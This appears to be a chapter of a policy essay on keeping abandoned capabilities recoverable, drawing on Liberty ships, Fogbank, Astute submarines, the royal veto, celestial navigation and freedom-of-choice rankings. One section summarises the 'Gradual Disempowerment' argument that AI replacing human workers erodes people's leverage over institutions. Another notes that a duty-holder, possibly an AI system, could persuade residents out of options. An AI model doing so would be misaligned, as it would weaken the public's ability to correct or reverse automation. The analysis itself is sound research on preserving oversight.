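E(t) is the factory's experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of ships it finished the month before, and δ is the share of earlier experience that survives each month. Researchers can't observe δ directly, so they look for the value that best explains the hours each ship took, given when the factory built the others.

Argote and her colleagues studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated δ, the share of a yard's experience retained from one month to the next, at about 0.75. At that rate, only about 3% of the experience would remain after a year without production.

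The Lockheed L-1011 airliner is a better test, because Lockheed's annual output varied from four aircraft to 42. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the company's records for all 250 aircraft, built between 1970 and 1984. The first 112 followed an ordinary learning curve, and the 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose again, reaching a new peak with the 181st aircraft in March 1980, when production had already recovered from a slump.

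Benkard attributes the loss of experience to aircraft makers laying people off in a slump and often being unable to rehire them. Lockheed's union agreement made this worse, because senior workers could move into other people's jobs when the workforce grew or shrank, and one vacancy could move as many as ten people. A factory can lose experience this way even if nobody forgets anything, since some of the workers who knew a job might be doing a different one in the same building.

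Adding δ to the traditional model removed more than three-quarters of its error. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, so 61% of experience would survive 12 months. He also estimated that doubling a factory's experience cuts the hours per aircraft by 35 to 40%. These estimates imply that a year without production would raise the hours for the next aircraft by roughly 40%.

| Time without production | Experience left at δ = 0.75 (Liberty ships) | Experience left at δ = 0.96 (L-1011) |
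|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 96% |
| 6 months | 18% | 78% |
| 1 year | 3% | 61% |
| 2 years | 0.1% | 38% |
| 5 years | Almost none | 9% |

The lower rows are extrapolations, since both estimates come from factories that were still producing. The Liberty ship figure may also greatly overstate forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary sources in the National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards were building. His estimates of forgetting are much smaller and may well be zero.

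Introducing a new product can look like forgetting, because unfamiliar work takes more hours. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978, and Benkard estimated that only about 70% of production tasks were common to both versions. Allowing for this raised his estimate of δ, though it stayed clearly below 1. Lockheed therefore probably did lose experience, but its 61% figure is not a sound estimate for a benefits office.

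### Fogbank

Starting again is harder after production has stopped altogether. The United States had to do this with a classified material, code-named Fogbank, used in some of its nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed more Fogbank.

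According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the NNSA had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained. The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant two years early so that staff could relearn the process. Meanwhile, they would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material.

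The new plant opened about a year late. The NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes for a time, and it put off the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the overrun came to $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

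GAO blamed management for much of this, and noted that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the programme. If the plant had opened on time, the staff might have had enough time to relearn the process, but they had to relearn it because the know-how had been lost.

The restart of production is better evidence of how little the records could replace. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which summarises an article from a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and made Fogbank that was purer than the original. But the warheads needed an impurity that the old process had left in, so the staff had to change the new process to match. Even a complete list of the steps would not have helped them if it didn't mention that the impurity mattered.

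In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said it had not lost the recipe for FOGBANK and that any new process brings difficulties, though it conceded that retirements had complicated the work. It also said the new material was at least as good as the old.

According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, people had cited the difficulty of making Fogbank after the know-how was lost as a reason to design new warheads instead of maintaining the old ones. The group replied that the government only had to give the work some priority. Production succeeded in 2008, so the loss was not permanent. However, a duty-holder that neglects an option can similarly cite the cost of restoring it as a reason to give it up.

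### British submarines

The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness began building the last of Britain's Vanguard-class submarines in 1993 and did not begin the first of the next class, the Astute, until 2001. It spent part of that time finishing the last Vanguard boat. But designers and hull builders finish their part of a submarine years before the people who test it, so some groups of staff had a much longer gap than others. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) lists design, engineering, construction, testing and management as separate skills that fade unless someone deliberately preserves them.

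The Ministry of Defence had planned for Astute to enter service in 2005, but the navy did not commission it until 2010. The House of Commons Defence Committee put the programme's delay at 57 months and the overrun on the first three boats at £1.35 billion, or 53%.

The ministry asked the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, what had gone wrong. *Learning from Experience*, by Schank, LaCroix and colleagues, reviewed the programme from its first requirements to its plans for maintenance. RAND concluded that both the ministry and industry had greatly underestimated the effect of the gap between the two classes. The builders' new design software also contributed, as did the ministry's decision to give its contractor responsibilities that officials used to keep. Nobody has separated the cost of the gap from the cost of these changes.

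Britain's ministry arranged for engineers from Electric Boat, an American yard that was still building nuclear submarines, to work on Astute. Fogbank's makers had no comparable outside producer to turn to. A town that wants its clerks back could borrow some from a neighbouring town that had kept them, but not if all its neighbours had automated at the same time.

### Can people uninvent a technology?

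If nobody still has the know-how, a later generation may have to invent the technology again. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen even to the atomic bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down and copied, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. Textbooks on nuclear physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but if weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last experienced designers would die without having taught anyone. The weapons would then be "uninvented", meaning that making them would again require much of the original work.

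Part of the evidence comes from the first atomic bombs. Some physicists expected the bombs to be easy to design once they had the plutonium and uranium. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory allowed for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

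Countries that tried to copy the bomb had similar trouble. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original, and that Britain's also took longer than the original, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb. This comparison exaggerates the importance of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war.

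MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed judgement to use them. One reason is that the programs left out some of the physics. A prediction within 25% of the measured yield counted as "pretty good", and designers adjusted the programs after each nuclear test. Experts have an interest in describing their judgement as irreplaceable, but the need to adjust the programs suggests that the explicit theory was incomplete.

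MacKenzie and Spinardi state three limits to this claim. People starting again would know roughly how hard the task is, which the first designers didn't. They could learn some of the skills from civilian nuclear power or from other weapons. They might also find a simpler route to a crude bomb. The same qualifications apply to the benefits office. Its successors would know that people once assessed claims by hand, and could learn from insurers or tax officials who still make similar judgements. However, they might not assess claims as the old clerks did, and might be unable to tell whether they were doing so. MacKenzie gives the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools but can't be sure they use Stone Age methods.

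People who want nuclear disarmament to last would welcome losing the ability to reverse it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a weapons programme as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that making disarmament harder to reverse means taking the whole network apart. That requires changing how people think and talk about nuclear weapons as well as destroying the warheads. A society that wants to keep an option has to preserve the network that supports it.

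### Legal powers that nobody uses

The right to reverse a decision may also exist only on paper. Lawyers call the lapse of a law through long disuse desuetude. In *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014), the constitutional scholar Richard Albert argues that a constitutional provision can lapse this way, even though its text remains, when political actors consciously leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it. His main example is the Canadian government's power to strike down provincial laws, which is still in the constitution but has not been used since 1943.

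The best-known British case is the royal veto. A bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, and the last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne in 1708. Parliament had passed a bill to arm a militia in Scotland, but her ministers advised her to refuse because a French fleet was carrying a rival claimant to the throne there. The case works much as Albert describes, though it doesn't fit the account exactly because Britain has no single constitutional text.

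The British monarch could still veto a bill simply by withholding the assent that Parliament requests. But people no longer accept that a hereditary ruler may overrule an elected parliament, so a monarch who refused might act lawfully and still lose the throne. Even two centuries of disuse did not settle the matter completely, since George V seriously considered refusing assent to the Irish Home Rule bill before the First World War, though he eventually gave it.

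Britain last called up conscripts in 1960. Parliament could pass a new conscription law within days, but the medical boards, training staff and barracks that once handled tens of thousands of conscripts a year have gone, and replacing them would take years. The contrast with the royal veto is imperfect, because conscription was unpopular too. But if opinion changed overnight, a monarch could use the veto the next morning, while the army could not train a large intake of conscripts for a long time.

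The distinction matters because only the first kind of lapse reflects a decision. People who came to reject the royal veto had reasons, which a mandate to keep it usable would override. But a power can also lose its staff and procedures without anyone rejecting it. Suppose the town's contract lets the council take back the benefits office at six months' notice, and the council doesn't use this power for 30 years. By then, there may be no official responsible for giving notice and no budget to cover the cost, and the supplier may have planned its business assuming that notice will never come.

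The supplier could then say that the town has rejected the power, since nobody has used it in a generation. Albert's conditions partly answer this, because disuse alone doesn't meet them. The supplier would have to show that councillors knew they had the power, had occasions to use it, and said publicly that they shouldn't. Even that would not be conclusive if the supplier had persuaded them.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. After 1708, ministers increasingly depended on a majority in the House of Commons, so they could usually stop an unwelcome bill before it reached the monarch. This made the veto unnecessary, which may have made it easier for people to reject later. Similarly, councillors who have never seen anyone take a service back may come to regard doing so as extreme.

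### Institutions that no longer need people

People still run the organisations discussed so far. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when AI systems replace most of those people. They argue that institutions serve people's interests partly because of formal controls, such as votes and laws, and partly because they can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People who are unhappy with an institution can therefore strike, refuse an order, or take their labour and money elsewhere.

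If AI does the work, people lose this leverage even if no laws change. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and people with less economic power would find it harder to resist. This can happen without a hostile AI. When the town replaces its clerks, it also loses people who could have refused to carry out an unlawful cut to benefits, or told a newspaper about it.

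This kind of irreversibility differs from the loss of know-how. The clerks might still be able to do the job, and residents might want them back, but neither group would have anything to withhold from a council that ignored them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Many political scientists have argued that this makes oil-funded governments less accountable. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian.

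Pensioners are another counterexample. They do no paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. A population that no longer worked might keep its influence in the same way, especially if it had strong courts and elections before AI took over the work.

Neither example tests the full argument. Workers also have reason to defend pensions, because they expect to retire one day. A government can pay police officers and election officials with oil money, but it still needs them to do their jobs, so even a very rich government depends on many people's cooperation. If AI systems did those jobs too, citizens could still vote to bring people back into them, but a government that wanted to ignore the result would no longer need the help of officials who might refuse.

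## What keeps an unused option usable?

Staff who run a service every day stay in practice and notice quickly when something breaks. If hardly anyone uses the service, somebody has to pay for other ways to keep staff in practice and find faults. The town that has automated its benefits office could hold unannounced drills, send a small share of real claims to clerks, keep people and equipment in reserve, or store records and training materials.

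| Method | What it preserves | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills without notice | The ability to start quickly | Staff time and disruption on the day | Staff learn the drill instead of the work |
| A small share of real work | Judgement, and working relations with doctors, suppliers and tribunals | Slower or worse service for some users | Each person gets too few cases, or only easy ones |
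| Paid reserves | Enough people and equipment to take over the whole load | Retainers, storage and repairs every year | They deteriorate unnoticed until someone needs them |
| Records and training materials | Procedures, forms and past decisions | Little, once someone has compiled them | They leave out what nobody thought to write down |

Keeping records is the cheapest way to keep an option usable, but also the least reliable on its own. The makers of Fogbank followed their records and still had to discover that an impurity mattered. Reserves can provide enough equipment without ensuring that it is ready to use, as the US military found when it activated its cargo ships without notice in 2019.

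Real work is probably the best way to preserve judgement, but there is too little of it to keep many clerks in practice. Suppose the town receives 2,000 claims a year and sends 5% of them, or 100, to clerks. Two clerks could decide 50 each and stay in practice, but they couldn't take over all 2,000. Ten clerks would get fewer than one claim a month each. The town might do better to give the real claims to two clerks and have them train eight reservists, whom it calls in for drills. Someone other than the duty-holder should draw the claims at random, because an automated system choosing them could pass on only the simplest.

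### How often to practise

A simple rule gives the longest safe gap between drills. Suppose that a share exp(−rt) of a capacity remains t years after the last practice, and that it must not fall below a level m. The capacity reaches m when exp(−rt) = m, so the staff must practise at least every

ln(1/m) ÷ r years

If the office loses 30% of its capacity in a year without practice, r is −ln(0.7), or about 0.357. With a floor of 80%, the gap is 0.223 ÷ 0.357, or about 0.63 years (seven and a half months).

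| Loss in a year without practice | Floor of 90% | Floor of 80% | Floor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 months | 25 months | 79 months |
| 30% | 3.5 months | 7.5 months | 23 months |
| 50% | 1.8 months | 3.9 months | 12 months |

The rule's most important assumption is that every drill fully restores the capacity. If each drill instead restored only half of what the clerks had lost, their capacity would fall to 80% before the first drill, recover to 90%, fall to 72% before the second, and eventually fall to about 67% before each drill. To stay above 80%, they would have to practise every four months.

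The rule also assumes a constant rate of loss, but the pooled studies of skill decay don't show a smooth curve, and repeated practice may slow the loss. It describes capacity with a single number, although accuracy seems to fade faster than speed. The drafters should therefore use the rate for whichever essential part of that capacity fades fastest. A drill can't restore a skill that a new clerk never had, so recruits need training first.

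If drills come at a fixed interval, a duty-holder can prepare for the day. The regulator could instead divide the calendar into periods of three and three-quarter months and pick a random drill date in each. No gap could then exceed seven and a half months, but the town would pay for twice as many drills.

### How the US Navy went back to the stars

In celestial navigation, sailors work out a ship's position from the exact time and the height of the sun, moon or stars above the horizon, which they measure with a sextant. A skilled navigator can locate a ship within about 1.5 miles. By 1995 the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS) could locate one within feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), and the US Navy gradually stopped teaching the older method.

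The dates depend on what counts as stopping. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says that the Navy's university training programme dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. The Los Angeles Times reports that the academy cut its compulsory course in 1998, so it may have kept some lessons until 2006. The Navy also ended training in the fleet in 2006.

The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy followed in the summer of 2015 on the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations. An officer in the academy's navigation department told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy had moved away from celestial navigation because computers were so good, but that "there's no backup". The newspaper emphasised cyberattacks, though Arneson thought ordinary faults in electrical systems or satellites were a more likely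 cause of failure.

When the Naval Academy reinstated celestial navigation, it could use materials from Timothy Tisch, an instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships and had never stopped teaching the subject. A reserve of retired experts, by contrast, lasts for one generation unless they train successors. In the early 1980s Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, set up the Navigation Foundation to "keep contact with all the people who taught it", as he says in KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak. It disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway explained, the old navigators had all died.

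The academy also brought back much less training than the headlines suggested. Students got three hours of theory within a broader course and did not learn to use a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator. The Navy's Surface Warfare School gave officers 26 hours, including sextant practice. An inspector who asked only whether each school taught celestial navigation would have passed both. The academy students with the most practice were probably on its offshore sailing team, which navigated by the stars in a race to Bermuda.

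### Practising without automation or AI

Aviation has the most developed guidance on planned practice. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines to have pilots sometimes fly by hand on ordinary flights. At least periodically, pilots should do so for the whole departure and arrival, and perhaps the whole flight, when the captain judges that conditions allow.

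*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) states that the FAA requires a minimum number of manual flying hours. But the FAA's guidance is not binding, and it advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, without validated scientific evidence. The same caution applies to the rule for drills, because it is only as reliable as the estimate of r.

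The FAA suggests quiet periods as one opportunity for manual flying. Frederick, who taught at a maritime college in New York, similarly argues that taking star sights in light traffic adds little to a deck officer's workload. But pilots most need manual flying skills in difficult conditions. The FAA found a pattern of manual-flying errors during abnormal events, which it linked to weak cognitive skills, and warns that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's true ability. It therefore recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual computer guidance, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

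Doctors support setting aside some practice without AI. Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 lung specialists in May 2026, and 84% saw a need for training sessions without it. About 70% supported formal rules, including a minimum number of procedures without AI. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, cancer-care staff proposed reserving some work for clinicians to do without AI. These are opinions, and neither study tested whether such measures work.

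The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the closest thing to a test, found no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues asked each doctor to perform at least 100 examinations before, during and after the period with AI. But they designed the trial to detect learning and deskilling, not to compare practice schedules, so it doesn't show how much unaided work is enough to maintain skill.

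It does give an idea of how practice without AI affects patients. Experienced doctors' patients were not measurably worse off when the doctors worked without AI. Inexperienced doctors working without AI missed polyps they would have found with it in about one patient in 13. Practice may therefore harm patients most when it is done by the doctors who most need it.

A hundred examinations are also far too few to tell whether one doctor's detection rate has declined. At a rate of 28%, chance alone gives a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. Between the first and last phases of the trial, one experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. A hospital could still use 100 unaided procedures as practice.

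The chief executive behind htmx, a programming tool, has imposed a weekly day without AI assistants and invites other companies to join through the website No AI Fridays, which gives no results from the practice.

### Does upkeep require creating demand?

Some programmers are already willing to practise working without AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of 30,903 developers, 59% said they avoided AI at work or school, and concern about losing skills was among the main reasons, according to IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*. But employers can discourage such practice. Microsoft made AI use a core measure in developers' appraisals, The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports. Amazon posted usage figures on internal leader boards, then took them down after news that some staff were automating needless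 tasks to climb the rankings. A mandate that relies on staff to stay in practice should forbid the duty-holder from penalising them for practising.

Unlike a programmer, who can practise alone, a clerk needs claims to practise on. Suppose that the clerks need 100 claims a year and only 30 residents want to see a clerk. The simplest way to find the other 70 is to have clerks decide claims that the automated system is also deciding, without seeing its answers. Only the system's decision takes effect, so no resident has to take part. However, the clerks don't meet these claimants, and may take less care over decisions that have no effect.

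The town could instead pick residents at random, offer them a small payment to use the counter and let them refuse. To remove the risk of a worse decision, it could give each of them whichever decision is more favourable, though it would then pay for any mistakes the clerks made in residents' favour. Random recruitment would also provide evidence of how clerks compare with the system, which the town couldn't get if the counter were closed.

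So the town has to get people to use the counter, but it doesn't have to make them prefer a clerk. A duty-holder that needs users has a reason to oversell the counter, so the regulator should limit paid recruitment to the number of claims needed for practice and check what the duty-holder tells people.

The experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that even honest recruitment will probably affect what people want. Residents who come to like the counter after trying it have learned something about it, but their wishes no longer show how many people would have wanted a clerk without the payment.

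### Could AI store the know-how instead?

All this expense may be unnecessary if a capable AI system can learn the clerks' work while they are still doing it. The system could teach new clerks when the town needs them, or take over the work itself.

A good deal of evidence shows that AI can supply skills people lack. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, in which those with AI did better at unfamiliar data-science tasks. Danjou, in *So I Will Never Write Code Again*, a programmer's blog, says that AI translated one of his company's programs into Rust, a language he can't write, with a month of review. AI can also teach. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed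 less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they got feedback on what their use of it meant for their own practice.

Later technology can also make a lost skill unnecessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery couldn't open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons could treat many of those complications without open surgery. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that people working with AI are often more capable than before, and that field evidence that they lose their unaided skills is thin and contested.

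These are strong reasons not to preserve every manual skill, but they don't show that the town could get its clerks back in time. Training a clerk takes 40 weeks in the earlier example, so an AI teacher would have to work more than nine times as fast to have one ready in 30 days. The consultants got their results while using AI, so those results don't show what they could do after losing it. In the years before the new methods arrived, Chehade's patients also needed surgeons who could operate the old way. The town should therefore keep paying for a skill until it has tested a substitute.

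An AI system can also pass on only what it has had a chance to learn. Danjou, who has AI agents write and review his code, says he can never give them what his company knows but never wrote down. A system that watched clerks for years and asked them about their decisions would capture much more than a manual. But it can watch them only while they are still doing the work, and experienced clerks have to check what it has learned. Once the experienced clerks have gone, a new clerk may be unable to tell a sound lesson from a plausible mistake.

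A backup is hardest to keep usable when it depends on the system it is meant to replace. Celestial navigation needs the exact time. The RNT Foundation's *Maritime Academies Teach GPS-Free Navigation… that Requires GPS* (2016) reports that most ships had got rid of their chronometers, so students learning to navigate without GPS took the time from GPS. Their training would have failed them in a GPS outage. Similarly, if the town wants its clerks back because the automated system has become unreliable, it can't safely rely on that system to train them.

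A second AI system from another supplier would help if it didn't share the first one's faults. The town could keep a copy offline, with its own power and records. As with rival providers, this protection is weaker if both systems run on the same underlying model.

Whether AI can carry out the reversal depends on which option the town wanted to keep. If the option is to get correct decisions without the present supplier, a second AI system may provide them more cheaply than clerks. If the option is for a person to decide, AI can help train that person but can't take her place. If the town wants to be able to manage without AI at all, every task it leaves to AI reduces that ability.

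Even so, AI could make upkeep cheaper. It could record clerks' reasons, write realistic practice claims and mark the answers, so the town could afford more drills. The regulator can test stored know-how much as it tests a clerk's. On a random date, it would disconnect the automated system, give the offline copy to people who have never assessed a claim, and count how many claims they decide correctly by the deadline.

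## Which unwanted alternatives should be kept open?

Drills, reserves and offline copies cost money, so a town or a country can afford them for only some of its options. If it kept the options people want most, a duty-holder could get rid of an option by making people want it less. Economists and philosophers have proposed several other ways to compare sets of options, mostly to measure how much freedom a person has.

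### Counting options

The simplest rule is that more options are better. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that this rule follows from three assumptions that look harmless:

1. People with only one option are equally unfree, whatever that option is.
2. Having two options gives a person more freedom than having only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

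Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car. They are equally free by the first assumption. If each can also use a red car, the third assumption implies that they are still equally free. A choice between a train and a red car therefore offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. The same reasoning extends to larger sets, so only the number of options matters.

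Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, use the car example to criticise rankings that ignore how different the options are. Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, says that Pattanaik and Xu considered their own result absurd and later rejected some of the assumptions behind it.

Although a duty-holder can't lower the number of available options by changing what people want, it can easily raise that number by adding near-identical ones. If a mandate required ten ways to claim a benefit, the duty-holder could close the service counter and offer ten versions of the same web form.

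### Counting only the options that matter

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only "essential" options, meaning those whose removal would leave a person less free. To compare two sets, they find the essential options in the combined set and see which original set contains more of them. If every option is essential, this is the same as counting all the options in each set.

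Puppe and Xu leave open what makes an option essential. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, shows a problem with defining the essential option as the one a person likes best. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all universities that teach medicine, and Bob adapts until he would rather be a farmer.

| Bob's favourite | Essential options without the ban | Essential options with the ban | Result |
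|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (before he adapts) | 1 | 0 | The ban makes him less free |
| Farmer (after he adapts) | 1 | 1 | The ban makes no difference |

Bob's case has the same structure as Berlin's contented prisoner. Under this version of the ranking, a duty-holder that first persuaded residents to prefer the automated service could close the benefits counter without reducing anyone's measured freedom.

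### Whose preferences are reasonable?

One remedy is to replace people's actual preferences with those a reasonable person could have. Costella traces this approach to Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982), among others. Bob no longer wants to be a doctor, but a reasonable person could want to be one, so the ban still counts as a loss.

It is hard to say whose preferences these are. Puppe and Xu mention the points of view that one person might take, the preferences of everyone in her society, and all the preferences that a reasonable person could conceivably have. If a mandate's drafters used the preferences of everyone in town, one resident who liked clerks best would be enough to make the counter essential, but the duty-holder would then have a strong reason to change that resident's mind. The duty-holder couldn't change what a reasonable person might conceivably want, but someone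 would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and Costella reports that no definition is generally accepted.

The choice of which preferences to consider largely determines the result. Foster (1993) points out in *Notes on Effective Freedom* that some collections of preferences give value only to the option a person would choose, while others give every option the same value, which amounts to counting options again.

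The philosopher Constanze Binder suggested deriving reasonable preferences from each person's own deeper values. Costella objects that people may not know how each of their values ranks the options, and that outsiders would have trouble finding out. An AI system that talks to residents every day might be able to learn this, but the same system might also be the duty-holder.

Puppe and Xu also show that their ranking can form a cycle. Suppose residents disagree about which of three helplines is best, but all of them would rather go to the counter than use any helpline. Some prefer a postal form to the counter, and others prefer a visiting adviser to it. The three helplines beat the form and the adviser by three essential options to two. The form and the adviser beat the counter by two to one. But the counter beats the helplines by one to zero, because nobody would choose a helpline if the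 counter were open. A council that compared these packages two at a time could keep switching to the higher-ranked one and return to the package it started with.

### What people express by choosing

Costella thinks that Bob's actual preferences are enough after all, if they are used differently. People express what they care about by choosing, and for that they need something to turn down. An option adds to what a person can express if it meets three conditions:

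- She can compare it, all things considered, with her favourite.
- She isn't indifferent between the two.
- Her favourite isn't better in every respect that she cares about.

After Bob adapts, he prefers farming overall, but medicine still serves some of his concerns better, perhaps the wish to cure people. Both careers therefore count as essential options, and the ban reduces his essential options from two to one. Costella argues that the main theories of adaptive preferences all support this. In those theories, people who adapt give their concerns different weights, weigh them badly or deceive themselves, but the options still rank as they did before on each concern.

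This would make demand suppression harder, because convincing residents that the automated service is better overall would no longer be enough. The duty-holder would have to convince them that a clerk is slower, less accurate, less kind and worse in every other way. Costella accepts that her proposal can't deal with a society that shapes people's concerns so thoroughly. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt is worse than a long dress by every standard she holds.

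Indifference is probably easier to produce than a strict preference. If residents stop caring whether a clerk or a machine decides, the option of a clerk fails the second condition and adds nothing. Costella's defence doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to people who come to think the remaining option strictly better.

### Measuring how different the options are

A council could instead consider the options' attributes. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, give each relevant attribute a weight and value a set by adding up the weights of all the attributes that at least one member has. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so a set containing both counts "mammal" only once. If being a mammal is the only attribute that any of the species share, whales and sharks share none, so the value of a set containing both is the sum of their separate values.

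Suppose the council values the benefits counter because a person decides the claim (weight 5) and because the service doesn't depend on the present AI supplier (weight 2). A second AI supplier is also independent (weight 2) and can handle the whole town at once (weight 3). Separately the two options are worth 7 and 5, but together they are worth 10 because independence counts only once. The second supplier adds 3 while the counter is open and 5 if the counter closes, so the council has to revalue the remaining options whenever it closes one.

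An option can therefore seem redundant shortly before it becomes valuable. Nehring and Puppe compare saving one of the few rhino species with saving a unique local species that still has many fairly distant relatives. The local species may be worth more at first, because the other rhino species share most of a rhino's distinctive features. But all rhino species are endangered, and if the others die out, the last one could be worth much more. A town's clerks may likewise seem unnecessary while neighbouring towns still have clerks, even if all those towns are about to automate.

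Persuasion doesn't change an option's attributes, but it can change the weights given to those attributes if the council sets the weights by survey. The weights are also hard to justify. Bervoets and Gravel think biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that it differs exactly twice as much. They propose using only the order of such differences and ranking each set by its two least similar members. But under that rule, a choice between walking and taking a train is as diverse as a choice among walking, cycling, driving and taking a train, so a duty-holder could keep two very different options and close everything in between.

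Another natural rule is to add whichever option differs more from the most similar option already in the set. Côté describes a proof by the philosopher Martin van Hees that, with four or more options, no consistent ranking of sets can always follow this rule.

### Noah's budget

None of these measures takes account of cost. Conservationists have to, because they can't afford to protect every species. *Playing Noah*, an article on the law and ethics of choosing among species, observes that Noah himself had no such problem, since God told him to bring every kind of animal. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, worked out which species should board when there isn't room for them all. The rule gives each species a priority

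R = (D + U) × ΔP ÷ C

Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains the terms. D is how distinctive the species is, and U is its other value, such as a panda's cuteness or a goat's usefulness. ΔP is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is what the project costs. Noah admits species in order of R until the money runs out. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) reports that applications of this approach have changed how conservation money is spent, for example in New Zealand.

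For a mandate, D is how much an option differs from the others, U is how useful it would be if people needed it, and ΔP is how much its practical availability would rise with upkeep. Suppose a country has a budget of 10 units and four options. All the figures are invented.

| Option | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper voting | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Running the power grid by hand | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
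| A third AI supplier, nearly identical to the first | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A second AI supplier | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 |

The country keeps the first three suppliers, which cost 7 units, and can't afford the fourth. The third would probably share the first one's faults, so it makes the list only because it is cheap.

Suppose the country sets U by asking people what they want today. Nobody asks to vote on paper or run the grid by hand, but many people want more AI suppliers.

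| Option | U from present demand | R | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third AI supplier | 3 | 2.7 | 1 | Keep |
| Paper voting | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | Keep |
| A second AI supplier | 5 | 0.56 | 5 | Keep |
| Running the power grid by hand | 0 | 0.375 | 4 | Drop |

The country drops the grid skill, although a long power failure would do as much damage as before. U should therefore come from an estimate of what would happen if the present arrangement failed.

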